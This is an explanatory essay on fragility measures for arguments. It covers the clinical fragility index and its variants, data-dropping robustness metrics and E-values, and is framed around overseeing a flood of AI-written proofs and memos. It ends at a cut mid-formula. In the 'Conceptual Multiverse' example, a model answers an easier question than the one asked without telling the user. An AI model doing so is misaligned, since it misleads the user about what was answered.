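# Measuring how fragile an AI-generated argument is to small changes in its premises

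## What it means for an argument to be fragile

An argument is fragile when a small change in what it rests on would reverse its conclusion. Medical researchers already measure this in clinical trials, and social scientists measure it in studies whose results may depend on how the analyst handled the data. Applying the idea to AI-written arguments is newer. AI systems now produce proofs, research papers and advice faster than people can read them, so a measure of fragility might help people decide which arguments to check.

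### Premises, conclusions and a memo about a drug

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) defines an argument as a structure in which some parts, the premises, offer support to another part, the conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists "because" and "since" among the words that signal a premise, and "therefore" and "so" among those that signal a conclusion.

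Suppose a hospital asks an AI system whether to make a certain drug its standard treatment. Some of its doctors already prescribe the drug. The system writes a memo that recommends it, on four premises:

- **p**: a clinical trial shows that the drug works.
- **q**: the hospital's patients resemble the patients in the trial.
- **r**: the hospital's own registry, its running record of treatments and outcomes, shows the same effect.
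- **s**: the drug's maker is reputable.

The hospital's standing rule is to adopt a drug if a trial shows that it works and there is at least one good reason to expect the same result in its own wards. The recommendation therefore needs p and at least one of q and r. If either q or r turns out to be wrong, the other is enough, but nothing can replace p. Premise s may reassure a reader, but the recommendation follows without it. The argument's logical form comes from an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013), in which the premises p, q, r and s lead to the conclusion "p and (q or r)".

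Idle premises like s are common. The system in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026) rewrites arguments as explicit premises and conclusions, and 32.2% of its reconstructions contained premises that played no part in proving the conclusion. The researchers removed these with a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. The solver deletes a premise only if no valid proof uses it, so in the memo it would remove s and keep both q and r. Arguments can also rely on unstated premises, such as the hospital's rule. Anyone who scores the memo has to decide whether that rule can change, and here it stays fixed.

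An argument is valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. The memo's argument is valid, given the rule. A valid argument can still have false premises, and philosophers call it sound only when its premises are true. Much everyday reasoning is inductive, meaning that its premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it. For example, a trial on several hundred patients supports the claim that a drug works, but later patients may respond differently. The memo's step from premises to recommendation is deductive, meaning that true premises would guarantee the recommendation, but the evidence for p is inductive.

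An argument flips when its conclusion changes to its opposite or crosses a stated threshold. The memo flips when "adopt the drug" becomes "do not adopt the drug". An argument is more fragile when a smaller change to its premises, among those allowed, is enough to flip it.

### Falsehood, invalidity and uncertainty

A fragile conclusion can be true. A candidate who wins an election by one vote has still won, even though one different ballot would have reversed the result. A false conclusion can also be hard to dislodge. If ten newspapers copy the same mistaken report, a reader who discards any one of them will still believe the mistake.

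"The maker is reputable, so the drug works" is an invalid argument because its premise could be true and its conclusion false. It fails without any change to its premise. Fragility is how easily an argument loses its support, so it makes little sense to call an argument fragile if it had no support to begin with. In *Beyond generalization*, a philosophical study of machine learning, Freiesleben and Grote (2023) take the same view of robustness, the usual term for the opposite of fragility. They define it relative to a model's performance under its training conditions, and regard a model that performs badly even under those conditions as having more pressing problems.

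Uncertainty is the concept most easily confused with fragility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this example: if it rains tomorrow I will get wet; it will rain tomorrow; so I will get wet. The argument is valid, but its conclusion is typically uncertain if the forecast is. Uncertainty concerns how likely a premise is to fail, while fragility concerns what would happen to the conclusion if it did. Freiesleben and Grote make much the same distinction. Quantifying uncertainty involves weighting each scenario by its likelihood, whereas establishing robustness involves treating every scenario within the chosen range alike. A single far-fetched scenario can therefore destroy robustness even when uncertainty is low. Similarly, a large and careful trial might make p almost certain, but the memo would still depend on it completely.

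### More arguments than anyone can check

An overseer is a person, or an automated system working on a person's behalf, who decides which AI outputs to check, trust or reject. A hospital pharmacist could easily check all four premises of one memo, but with several hundred memos would have to choose what to check.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, covering 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which the other two depended (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). That August, the mathematician Terence Tao had argued in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that if AI tools become capable enough, their proofs will pile up faster than people can verify them. The online database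 of problems posed by Paul Erdős already held dozens of AI-generated submissions, and for a substantial number of them, no expert had volunteered to check the proof and vouch for it.

The strain on reviewers extends beyond mathematics. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) reports that the main track of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, with more than 20,000 reviewers to handle them. These figures cover all papers and do not isolate the effect of AI, but they show how much reviewing the field needed before AI systems could write whole papers at scale.

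Volume is also a problem for the AI systems themselves. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes groups of AI agents that build on a shared store of proved results. If the agent that checks new results is too lenient, false results accumulate in the store and ruin the run. The paper proposes a "one-sided" verifier, which rejects as many invalid solutions as possible while keeping the share of valid solutions it rejects below a small tolerance. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) pursues the same goal with a system that proposes errors and confirms them separately, so that experts can spend their limited time on the candidates that survive. To be useful, a fragility score must likewise catch bad arguments without rejecting many good ones.

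A fragility score could also restore some of the information that AI writing can hide about which steps need the most care. Tao observes that the hard parts of a human-written proof tend to leave traces, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma (a smaller result on the way to the main one). Readers can use these traces to decide where to slow down. An AI-polished proof can make the routine and difficult steps look equally easy. Similarly, the memo states its four premises with equal confidence, though its recommendation fails without p and is unaffected by the loss of s.

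Mathematicians can avoid relying on anyone's reputation or diligence by translating a proof into a formal language in which a computer checks every step. No such program can establish that a hospital's patients resemble those in a trial. Many questions people ask AI systems are even more open. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether we should fear death and is told that fearing it is not useful. The model has answered an easier question without telling the user. The original question has no answer key, so an overseer cannot mark the reply right or wrong. The overseer can still find out which hidden decisions the reply depends on, and whether a different but equally defensible decision would have changed the answer.

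### Four choices behind any measure

Calling an argument fragile means little without further detail. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on the European Union's AI Act, separates "robustness of what" from "robustness to what". Freiesleben and Grote's definition requires a target that should stay stable, a modifier that someone changes, a domain that limits the changes, and a tolerance for how far the target may move. When the target is an argument's conclusion, the modifier is the unit being changed, the domain is the set of allowed changes, and the tolerance determines when the conclusion counts as flipped. This definition gives only a yes or a no, so anyone who wants a number must also decide whether to report the smallest change that flips the conclusion or the share of changes that do.

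The unit of change might be one of the memo's four premises, a patient in the trial behind p, a decision the trial's statisticians made, or a step in the AI system's reasoning. The choice of unit can greatly change how fragile the memo appears. For example, the trial's result might depend on the outcomes of a handful of patients, which nobody would discover by adding or removing whole premises. The number of premises also depends on wording. Another writer might split p into three: that the trial assigned patients to treatments at random, that its staff recorded the outcomes correctly, and that luck cannot easily explain the difference between the groups.

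No interesting conclusion survives every conceivable change to its premises. If p is replaced with "the drug kills most people who take it", the memo's recommendation fails, whatever the other premises are. A measure of fragility therefore needs a list of allowed changes, and a longer list makes any argument look more fragile. One measure might only delete premises. Another might replace a premise with its opposite, or with a falsehood plausible enough to fool a careful reader. Adding premises affects deductive and inductive arguments differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a new premise can never make a valid deductive argument invalid, but new information often undermines arguments that are not strictly deductive. News of a second, larger trial that found no effect would not change the memo's logic, but it would remove much of the reason to believe p. A measure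 that only deleted premises from the memo would not test that change.

Even for a recommendation, anyone measuring fragility has to decide what counts as a flip. If p fails, the memo no longer gives the hospital a reason to adopt the drug, but that does not show the drug is useless. For a hospital that keeps its present treatment unless it has such a reason, this reverses the decision. A historian who loses a key document, however, might only suspend judgement.

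In medicine, the flip is often a change in whether a result is statistically significant. Even if the drug did nothing, patients who took it would still fare a little better or worse than the others by luck. The p value (which has nothing to do with premise p) is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one the trial found, assuming that the drug has no effect and that the rest of the statistical model holds. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when its p value is below 0.05. In *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, Wasserstein and Lazar (2016) set out the American Statistical Association's position that a p value is not the probability that the drug is useless, and that a claim does not turn from false to true at the threshold. The p value also does not measure how much good the drug does, since a very large trial can make a trivial benefit significant.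 They quote the statistician George Cobb, who complained that universities teach 0.05 because journals use it and that journals use it because universities teach it. If a p value moves from 0.049 to 0.051, the result flips from significant to not significant, although the evidence has barely changed.

The choice between measuring the smallest change and the share of changes has a long history in image recognition, where researchers alter a picture slightly and check whether the software still labels it correctly. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, contrasts finding the largest distance from the original picture within which no alteration causes an error with estimating the proportion of random alterations that cause one. The worst case matters when an attacker is searching for it. For systems in ordinary use, Zhao considers the proportion more practical, since keeping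 the risk acceptably low is often enough. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) adds that the distance to the nearest error is not enough to determine how robust a prediction is. The two measures can also differ for arguments. Two arguments might each be one change away from being overturned, even though almost any change would overturn the first and only one particular change would overturn the second.

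Measuring fragility as the share of changes that overturn a conclusion requires an estimate of how often each change occurs. Engineers can sometimes estimate that for blurred or badly lit photographs. Nobody has comparable figures for the ways in which a hospital memo goes wrong, so a share computed for the memo would partly reflect whatever mix of changes the scorer happened to try. Measuring the smallest change that overturns the conclusion requires no such figures, but it treats remote possibilities the same as likely ones. The fragility index is an established measure of this second kind. It counts the patients whose outcomes would have to differ before a trial's result lost or gained statistical significance. Multiverse analysis, in which researchers run every defensible version of an analysis and see how the conclusion varies, is well suited to reporting a share.

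## Counting the patients whose outcomes would flip a clinical trial

Premise p of the hospital memo, that a clinical trial shows the drug works, depends on individual patients' outcomes. Suppose doctors prescribe the drug to prevent heart attacks, and researchers gave it to 100 patients and a placebo to 100 others. One patient in the drug group had a heart attack, compared with nine in the placebo group, a difference with a p value of about 0.018. If one more patient on the drug had had a heart attack, the p value would have been about 0.058, which is not statistically significant, so the trial's fragility index is 1.

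### How the count works

The statistician Stuart Pocock warned in 1985 that readers should be sceptical of a significant result that a single event could undo. In 1990 the epidemiologist Alvan Feinstein proposed a "unit fragility index". He changed one patient in one group from "no event" to "event", changed one patient in the other group the opposite way, and measured how much the estimated difference between the groups moved. In the memo's trial this would turn 1 against 9 into 2 against 8, and shrink the difference from 8 percentage points to 6. In 1991 Stephen Walter tied the idea to statistical significance. In *The statistical significance of randomized controlled trial results is frequently fragile* (2014), Walsh, Srinathan and colleagues turned it into a count of patients, which they thought doctors would find easier to interpret. The memo's trial figures come from a hypothetical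 example in that paper.

Their procedure needs two groups of equal size and an outcome, called an event, that each patient either has or does not have:

1. Write down how many patients in each group had the event and how many did not.
2. Calculate the p value with Fisher's exact test. If it is already 0.05 or more, the index is 0.
3. In the group with fewer events, change one patient from "no event" to "event", so that the group stays the same size.
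4. Calculate the p value again, and repeat step 3 until it reaches 0.05. The index is the number of changes made.

Fisher's exact test assumes that the drug does nothing, so the same ten patients would have had heart attacks in either group, and chance alone put most of them in the placebo group. The probability that exactly k of the ten ended up in the drug group is C(100, k) × C(100, 10 − k) ÷ C(200, 10), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k patients from n. The probabilities for k = 0 and k = 1 add up to about 0.0092. An equally lopsided split in the other direction is just as likely, which doubles the figure to 0.018. With a second heart attack in the drug group, there are eleven in all, and the same calculation gives 0.058.

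| Change to the memo's trial | Heart attacks, drug group | Heart attacks, placebo group | p value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 100 | 9 of 100 | 0.018 |
| One more in the drug group | 2 of 100 | 9 of 100 | 0.058 |
| One fewer in the placebo group | 1 of 100 | 8 of 100 | 0.035 |
| Two fewer in the placebo group | 1 of 100 | 7 of 100 | 0.065 |

Even after the flip, the drug would appear to cut the risk of a heart attack by 78%, compared with 89% before.

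Walsh and colleagues compare this trial with a much larger one, in which 200 of 4,000 patients on a drug had heart attacks, against 250 of 4,000 on a placebo. The p value is again about 0.02, but one more heart attack in the drug group barely changes it, and it takes nine more to flip the result.

Other researchers extended the count to trials that found no significant difference. The reverse fragility index is the smallest number of patients whose outcomes would have to differ for such a trial to become significant. *Fragility measures for typical cases* (Alexander, Baer and colleagues, 2026) simulates a trial in which 20 of 400 treated patients had an event, against 15 of 400 in the control group, with a p value of 0.49. If seven of the control patients who had the event had not had it, the p value would have been 0.03, so the reverse index is 7. A signed index puts all trials on one scale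 by giving the nonsignificant ones negative numbers, so this trial scores −7 and the memo's trial scores 1.

The fragility quotient is the fragility index divided by the number of patients in the trial, and it can reverse the index's ranking of two trials. The memo's trial has an index of 1 and 200 patients, so its quotient is 0.5%. The larger trial has an index of 9 and 8,000 patients, so its quotient is about 0.1%. The memo's trial is therefore more fragile than the larger one by the index but less fragile by the quotient. Condon, Sexton and colleagues (2020), in *The weakness of fragility index exposed*, doubt that simply dividing by the number of patients makes trials of different sizes comparable.

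All these measures change patients' outcomes but keep every patient in the trial and in their assigned group. Some measures used in other fields drop observations instead.

### What the surveys found

Walsh and colleagues searched five leading medical journals from 2004 to 2010 and found 399 suitable trials that reported a significant result in their abstracts. The median index was 8, and a quarter of the trials had an index of 3 or less. Forty trials had an index of 0 because their results were significant under the original researchers' method but not under Fisher's exact test. Most of those 40 had used a method that took account of when events happened as well as how many there were.

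LIMIT-2, one of the most fragile trials, tested intravenous magnesium in 2,316 patients with suspected heart attacks. It found 24% fewer deaths in the magnesium group (p = 0.04), but its fragility index was 1. Three years later, a trial with more than 58,000 patients found no benefit. Walsh and colleagues suggest that doctors might have hesitated to act on LIMIT-2 had they known that its statistical significance depended on one patient's outcome, though one case cannot establish that a low index generally predicts a reversal.

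Later surveys mostly found lower figures. In 2020, Holek, Bdair and colleagues combined reviews from many fields of medicine and reported a mean index of 4. Abdel Khalik, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Recurring low statistical robustness in orthopaedic surgery*, found 84 fragility surveys in orthopaedics alone. Eighteen of these covered a whole subspecialty and reported a median index. Those medians ranged from 1 to 6, with a midpoint of 3. For nonsignificant results, the midpoint of the reverse index was 5.

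After 84 surveys, orthopaedic researchers still haven't agreed how low a trial's fragility index must be for the trial to count as fragile. Oeding, Ayeni and colleagues (2024), in *Are orthopaedic randomized controlled trials as statistically fragile as portrayed?*, complain that reviewers call their field's trials fragile whether the median index is one or seven, and suspect that pressure to publish encourages alarming conclusions.

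### Patients who drop out

Many reviewers have used the number of patients lost to follow-up, meaning those whose outcomes the researchers never learned, in place of an agreed threshold. If a trial lost ten patients and has an index of 4, it seems the missing patients could have reversed the result. In the survey by Walsh and colleagues, 162 (53%) of the 306 trials that clearly reported these losses had an index below the number lost.

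Oeding and colleagues show that the fragility index and the number of patients lost to follow-up are not comparable. In their example, 40 of 50 patients succeeded with an experimental treatment, against 26 of 50 with the control treatment. The p value is 0.006 and the fragility index is 4. Suppose the trial had also lost four patients, two from each group, and that both in the experimental group failed while both in the control group succeeded. Adding them raises the p value only to 0.023, and it takes eight such patients to flip the result.

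Changing a patient's outcome has a larger effect than adding a patient. When a treated patient changes from success to failure, the group loses a success and gains a failure, while a missing patient whose treatment failed only adds a failure. The comparison also assumes the worst about everyone who dropped out. The 53% figure therefore overstates how many trials their missing patients could have reversed. Even a few missing patients can matter, though, if they left because the treatment was making them ill.

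A better method is to keep the observed outcomes fixed and vary only the missing ones. Baer, Fremes and colleagues do this in *On clinical trial fragility due to patients lost to follow up* (2021). They treat the missing outcomes as random and open to modification, and apply the method to three trials of heart bypass surgery. The method addresses the doubt that reviewers were trying to measure when they compared the fragility index with the number of patients lost to follow-up, but it cannot establish why those patients left.

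### What the index adds to the p value

The most common criticism of the index is that it mainly restates the p value. *Paediatric surgical trials, their fragility index, and why to avoid using it* (Schröder, Muensterer and Oetzmann von Sochaczewski, 2022) reports a correlation of −0.71 between the index and the p value in 87 publications on children's surgery. Condon and colleagues examined 43 trials behind the guidelines for treating severe brain injury. After they excluded two very large trials, the correlation between the signed index and the logarithm of the p value was −0.83. Of the 21 orthopaedic surveys that looked for correlations, most of those that tested the p value found that the index was higher when the p value was smaller.

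The index also discards some of the information in the p value. In the children's surgery trials, results with an index of 1 had p values from 0.003 to 0.039, and anyone who saw only the index would treat them as equally weak. Schröder and colleagues calculate that a p value of 0.039 is about as surprising as throwing between four and five heads in a row with a fair coin, and 0.003 about as surprising as throwing eight.

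Part of the difference between the index and the p value comes from the size of the trial. Across 22 reviews, Holek and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between the median index and the median number of patients. Among the individual trials surveyed by Walsh and colleagues, the index had a correlation of only 0.28 with the number of patients, but 0.64 with the number of events. Taking medians over whole reviews probably hides much of the variation between trials, so 0.95 exaggerates how well size alone would predict the index of any one trial. The number of events matters more than the number of patients because even a trial with thousands of patients may have only a dozen deaths to compare.

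This dependence on size is controversial. Walsh and colleagues compare the memo's trial with the larger trial that has the same p value, and argue that the small trial deserves less confidence. Schröder and colleagues, citing Potter's *Dismantling the Fragility Index* (2020), argue the opposite because the small trial's drug cut heart attacks by 89% and the large trial's by 20%. In their view, a measure that ranks the large trial higher gives more weight to size than to a much stronger effect. They also cite a real trial of an operation on unborn babies with a hole in the diaphragm. Babies who received conventional treatment had ten times the risk of death of those who had the operation, but the trial's index was only 3.

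Which side is right depends on what the reader doubts. The p value already allows for the small size of the memo's trial, so if every outcome is correct, an index of 1 gives no further reason for suspicion. The index is useful to a reader who doubts the records, perhaps because the doctors who diagnosed heart attacks knew which patients were taking the drug. One wrong diagnosis would be enough to make the memo's result no longer statistically significant. However, larger trials also contain more mistakes. If one diagnosis in 400 is wrong, the memo's trial would contain half a mistake on average and the larger trial twenty. Random mistakes would partly cancel out between the groups, but mistakes that consistently favoured the drug could easily exceed the larger trial's index of 9. An index therefore means little until the reader compares it with the number of mistakes the trial could plausibly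 contain.

Statisticians who want to abandon significance thresholds have a more basic objection to the index, which is that it still depends on whether a result is significant. In *Fragility index is too fragile* (2017), Gelman calls the index "a clever idea but built on a foundation of sand" for this reason. Walsh and colleagues accept many of the complaints about p values, but they expect doctors to keep using p values and want to provide an equally simple measure to use alongside them.

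Alexander and colleagues go further and treat the index itself as a test. A signed index above 0 is equivalent to a p value below 0.05. Requiring an index above 3, for example, is therefore a stricter test, which fewer useless treatments would pass by chance. They see a case for being stricter because medical findings are often reversed. But a doctor could more simply lower the p value threshold. Requiring a minimum index tightens the test more for small trials than for large ones, and someone would have to justify that difference.

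### Trials of treatments that work

Researchers usually decide how many patients to recruit by calculating a trial's power, the probability that it will produce a significant result if the treatment has an effect of the size they expect. At 80% power, a common target, one in five trials of a treatment that works as expected will fail to reach significance. Recruiting more patients increases power, but it also costs more and exposes more people to whichever treatment turns out to be worse.

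Condon and colleagues used simulated trials to find out what fragility index a sound trial of a working treatment should have. They used five levels of power, from 50% to 90%. At each level, they combined control-group risks of 5% to 40% with treatment effects that ranged from halving the risk to doubling it. This gave 152 combinations per level and 760 in total. For each combination, they calculated the number of patients needed, assigned each group its expected number of events, and calculated the signed fragility index.

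| Power of the simulated trials | Median index | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −3 | −12 to −2 |
| 60% | −2 | −4 to −1 |
| 70% | 1 | −2 to 9 |
| 80% | 4 | 1 to 25 |
| 90% | 10 | 2 to 55 |

Every treatment in the simulation had a real effect, yet the median index at 80% power was only 4. The median of 8 in the leading journals and the midpoint of 3 in orthopaedics are both within the range that ordinary trials of effective treatments would produce. Rejecting every trial with an index of 3 or less would discard many correct findings along with the mistaken ones.

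Two features of the simulation affect how closely its exact figures apply to real trials. Condon and colleagues gave each simulated trial the expected number of events instead of drawing outcomes at random, so each one represents the average result for its design. Real trials vary by chance, and many would score lower or higher. They also chose the number of patients using a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in only one direction, but calculated the index with the stricter two-sided version of Fisher's test. Trials planned for a two-sided test would have more patients and somewhat higher indices. A fixed cut-off would still not be justified, because the index also varied widely within each level of power.

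Schröder and colleagues argue that low fragility indices follow from the way researchers design trials. They say a trial with just enough patients to detect the smallest worthwhile effect will produce a p value slightly below 0.05. This is an overstatement, because the expected result of a trial with 80% power in a two-sided test corresponds to a p value of about 0.005. Still, the result of any one trial can easily be much closer to the threshold, and funders don't pay for more patients than the design requires.

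A low index is some evidence against a treatment. When a useless drug reaches significance by luck, its p value is between 0.01 and 0.05 about four times in five. For a working drug in a trial with 80% power, only about a quarter of the significant results fall in that range. But a doctor could get this evidence from the p value alone, without counting any patients.

Some of the statisticians who worked on the repairs below have proposed designing trials to reach a higher index. Schröder and colleagues report that aiming for an index of 15 would have required 45% more patients in one heart disease trial, and that aiming for 25 would have required 89% more in another. They consider it unethical to keep assigning patients to a treatment that already appears inferior just to raise the index.

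### Allowing only likely changes

The original index allows any patient's outcome to change, however unlikely that is. In 2020, Walter, Thabane and Briel gave examples in which the few changes needed to flip a trial's result were unlikely to occur. They proposed judging a trial on the size and stability of its estimated effect as well as on its significance. A significant and stable effect could still be too small to matter to patients, so they judge clinical importance separately. Their approach describes a trial more fully but no longer reduces it to a single count.

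Baer, Gaudino and colleagues, in *Fragility indices for only sufficiently likely modifications* (2021), still count patients but allow only changes in outcome that have at least a minimum probability, q, which the user chooses. The rates observed in the trial can supply the probabilities. In the memo's trial, 1% of the patients on the drug had a heart attack, so changing one of the others to "heart attack" has a probability of 1%. If q is 5%, the index does not allow that change. It does allow changing a placebo patient from "heart attack" to "no heart attack", since 91% of that group had none. The result flips after two such changes, so the restricted index is 2 instead of 1. It stays at 2 for any q above 1% and up to 91%.

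This prevents a trial from scoring as fragile merely because of outcomes that almost never happen. The same paper extends the index beyond yes-or-no outcomes in two groups to other kinds of data and other statistical tests. The result still depends on a significance threshold, and the user now also has to choose q.

Judging each patient separately can also mislead, because an event that is unlikely for any one patient may not be unlikely for the group. If each of the 100 patients on the drug has a 1% risk of a heart attack, two or more will have one in about 26% of trials. With q at 5%, the restricted index excludes the change from one heart attack to two because each patient's risk is only 1%, although a repeat of the trial could easily produce two.

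### Asking about typical patients

Even when every change is plausible, the patients who could flip a result may be unusual. In the simulated trial with 20 events against 15, the index of −7 depends on changing the outcomes of seven control patients who had an event. Only 15 of the trial's 800 participants (about 1.9%) fit that description. There are more than 4 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose seven people from 800, and the ordinary index requires only that one of those groups could reverse the result.

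Alexander and colleagues propose a stochastic fragility index. It is the smallest group size at which more than a chosen share of all possible groups of patients could reverse the trial's result if some or all of their members had had different outcomes. They recommend a share of one half.

In the memo's trial, any one of the 99 patients on the drug who had no heart attack could flip the result alone. They make up 49.5% of the 200 participants, just short of the half needed for a stochastic index of 1. About three quarters of all possible pairs include at least one of them, so the index is 2. The trial remains fragile on this measure because the patients who could flip it are not unusual.

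The index changes more for the trial with 20 events against 15, from an ordinary value of −7 to a stochastic value of about −18. The trial could become significant if the control group had seven fewer events or if the treated group had nine more, since 29 against 15 has a p value of about 0.04. The treated group contains 380 patients without an event, almost half of all the participants, so a random group of 18 will usually include enough of them, possibly with a few control patients who had an event, to reverse the result.

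Alexander and colleagues also apply the idea to the US presidential election of 2000. Al Gore would have won if 538 more people in Florida who had not voted for president had voted for him. A random sample of registered voters from the whole country would need about 30,000 people to be more likely than not to include 538 such Floridians. The figure of 538 measures how close the result was in Florida, while 30,000 also reflects how rare such people were among American voters.

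The stochastic index is easy to misread because it counts everyone in the group, not only the people whose outcomes change. Alexander and colleagues combine their method with the restriction to likely changes in an analysis of a study of 1,629 smokers, described below. They require each change to have a probability of at least 90%. The index is −1,517, although only about 30 people's outcomes need to change. Just 33 people in the study have a change that is both likely enough and in the right direction, so a group must include nearly everyone to be likely to contain enough of them.

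Like the original index, both methods measure the worst case, because they use the most damaging combination of patients and changes that their rules allow. A user who combines the methods has to choose two settings, and Alexander and colleagues have so far illustrated their approach only on the study of smokers and the election.

The study of smokers followed people over two decades and compared those who quit with those who continued. By 1992, 102 of the 428 quitters had died, against 216 of the 1,201 who kept smoking. Taken at face value, quitting was associated with a higher risk of death, with a p value of 0.01. The original procedure fails here because it adds deaths to the group with fewer deaths. That group is the quitters, who already had the higher death rate, so adding deaths would only strengthen the result. *Nonattainability of the Fragility Index* (2026) examines whether the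 original procedure always produces a finite number. Alexander and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing changes in either direction. They obtain an index of 6, meaning that the result would lose significance if six of the quitters who died had survived. The stochastic index is 21.

The result looks sturdier than that of the memo's trial by either count. But the two groups may have differed in how long they had smoked, which could affect the risk of death. When Alexander and colleagues adjusted for years of smoking, the p value rose from 0.01 to 0.41. This one change to the analysis made the result non-significant without changing anyone's outcome.

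## Fragility measures from epidemiology and social science

The fragility index changes only patients' outcomes, so it cannot detect a weakness like the one that adjusting for years of smoking revealed. Epidemiologists and social scientists also test findings by deleting observations, supposing that an unrecorded cause affected the results, or analysing the same data in a different way.

### Deleting observations

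A government might fund small loans to poor households because a trial found that such loans raise business profits. If the finding depends on a few households in the trial, it may not hold in a slightly different population. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2021), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, therefore look for the smallest share of a dataset whose removal would reverse the conclusion.

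Trying every possible group of observations would take far too long. A dataset of 400 people contains more than a billion groups of four, and at one second per analysis the search would last over 33 years. Broderick and colleagues use an approximation:

1. Give every observation a weight of 1, and calculate how quickly the estimate changes as that weight falls. This rate is the observation's influence score.
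2. Rank the observations by how far their removal should push the estimate towards a flip, and add up the scores from the top until the total is large enough.
3. Delete those observations and run the original analysis again.

In a trial that compares two averages, a treated household's score is its distance from the treated group's average, divided by the number of treated households. One household with enormous profits can therefore have a large score while most have scores near zero. If the conclusion flips in step 3, the researchers have proved that a small set can reverse it. If it does not, another set of the same size still might.

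The largest of seven trials of microcredit, or small loans, covered 16,561 households in Mexico. Access to loans appeared to lower profits by $4.55 every two weeks, but the standard error (the typical size of an estimate's sampling error) was $5.88, so the result was far from statistically significant. Removing one particular household changed the estimate to a gain of $0.40, and removing 15 households made it a significant gain of $7.03. The change from a loss to a gain matters little because the original estimate was too noisy to establish a direction. The change in significance is more troubling because removing fewer than one household in a thousand changed the conclusion from "no detectable effect" to "microcredit raises profits".

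Precise results can also change sign when a small share of the data is removed. In 2008 Oregon held a lottery for places in Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. A year later, winning the lottery had raised the share of people who rated their health as better than "poor" by 2.9 percentage points, more than five standard errors from zero. Broderick and colleagues reversed the sign by deleting 156 people, or 0.67% of the sample. Deleting 224 people (0.96%) gave a statistically significant result in the opposite direction. For another outcome, the number of days on which poor health did not disrupt normal activities, deleting 11 people made the result statistically insignificant.

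A small standard error gives little protection because it shrinks as the sample grows, while the effect of deleting a fixed share of the data does not. With N observations and noise σ, which measures how widely the influence scores are spread, the standard error is σ/√N, so an estimate is significant when it is more than about 1.96σ/√N from zero. If the influence scores follow a bell curve, deleting the most influential 1% of observations moves the estimate by about 0.027σ, whatever the value of N. To keep its sign after this deletion, an estimate must be about 2.7 standard errors from zero with 10,000 observations and about 27 with a million.

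The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary if researchers drew new samples from the same population. Deleting the most influential observations is a much harsher test, because random sampling would almost never leave out exactly those people. Broderick and colleagues recommend more caution about applying results that fail this test to different populations, but they do not recommend discarding them. They also point out that, in a large enough sample, deleting any fixed share of the data can turn a non-significant result into a significant one. A finding of "no significant effect" will therefore always look fragile in a very large study, even if the treatment does nothing.

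Some results are less fragile. In a trial of cash payments to poor Mexican families, Broderick and colleagues had to delete 697 households, or 6.6% of the sample, to turn the estimated rise in the families' own spending in the last survey into a fall. The payments also appeared to raise spending among neighbours who were not eligible for them, but deleting three households made that result non-significant. The original researchers had already removed the neighbours with the most extreme spending, so trimming outliers had not solved the problem. Shiffman, Giordano and Broderick (2023) found similar fragility in biology in *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?*, which compared gene activity in cells from healthy people and from people with ulcerative colitis. Deleting under 1% of the cells could flip the results for thousands of genes, and deleting a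 single cell could flip them for hundreds.

The approximation can also miss real fragility. Influential observations sometimes mask one another, so none stands out until the others are removed. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, found that several approximations failed this way even in regressions with one explanatory variable. The only method that passed all their tests was a simple "greedy" one, which repeatedly deletes the most influential observation and reruns the analysis.

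However, *Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) shows that the greedy method can end with the wrong set because it cannot undo an early deletion. The paper gives an exact method for a common type of regression. Deleting a set of observations changes the estimate by W/G, where W is the sum of the deleted observations' contributions and G is the remaining variation in the explanatory variable. The algorithm starts with a guess η for the largest possible value of this ratio and gives each observation the score w + ηc, where w is its contribution to W and c is the amount its deletion would subtract from G. It then selects the k observations with the highest scores, calculates W/G for that set, and uses the result as the next η. When the set stops changing, no other set of k observations has a larger effect. In the microcredit trials, 15 deletions or fewer were enough to flip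 the sign of the estimate in every country. The influence scores had suggested 16 for Mongolia.

Even an exact count doesn't show whether anything is wrong with the data. The search selects the most influential observations, so they will have a lot of influence even in a healthy dataset. Konrad and Kuschnig (2025), in *Testing Most Influential Sets*, test whether a set has more influence than chance would explain. They divide the rest of the data into blocks, find the largest influence in each, and use these maxima to estimate how large the maximum for the whole dataset should be.

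In records of 20,800 law students, deleting 77 students flipped the sign of an estimated racial difference, but the combined influence of those 77 was within the expected range. A different set of 17 students had excessive influence (p = 0.019), although deleting them only made the estimate smaller. In a study of 1,295 sparrows, one bird hid a clear relationship between head size and leg length. Its two measurements would look normal if they were swapped, so someone may have entered them in the wrong columns.

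### Supposing a hidden cause

Premise r of the hospital memo is based on the hospital's registry, where doctors chose who received the drug. Suppose patients without the drug had heart attacks at twice the rate of patients with it, a risk ratio (RR) of 2. The drug may have prevented heart attacks, or doctors may have prescribed it mostly to non-smokers, who have fewer heart attacks anyway. Smoking would then be a confounder, a factor linked to both the treatment and the outcome that can create an association between them. Deleting a few patients would not reveal this confounding, because it affects the whole registry.

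VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, proposed the E-value as a measure of how strong such a confounder would have to be. Suppose a confounder multiplies the risk of a heart attack by at most a, and is at most b times as common among untreated patients as among treated ones. It can then inflate the risk ratio by a factor of at most

B = ab ÷ (a + b − 1).

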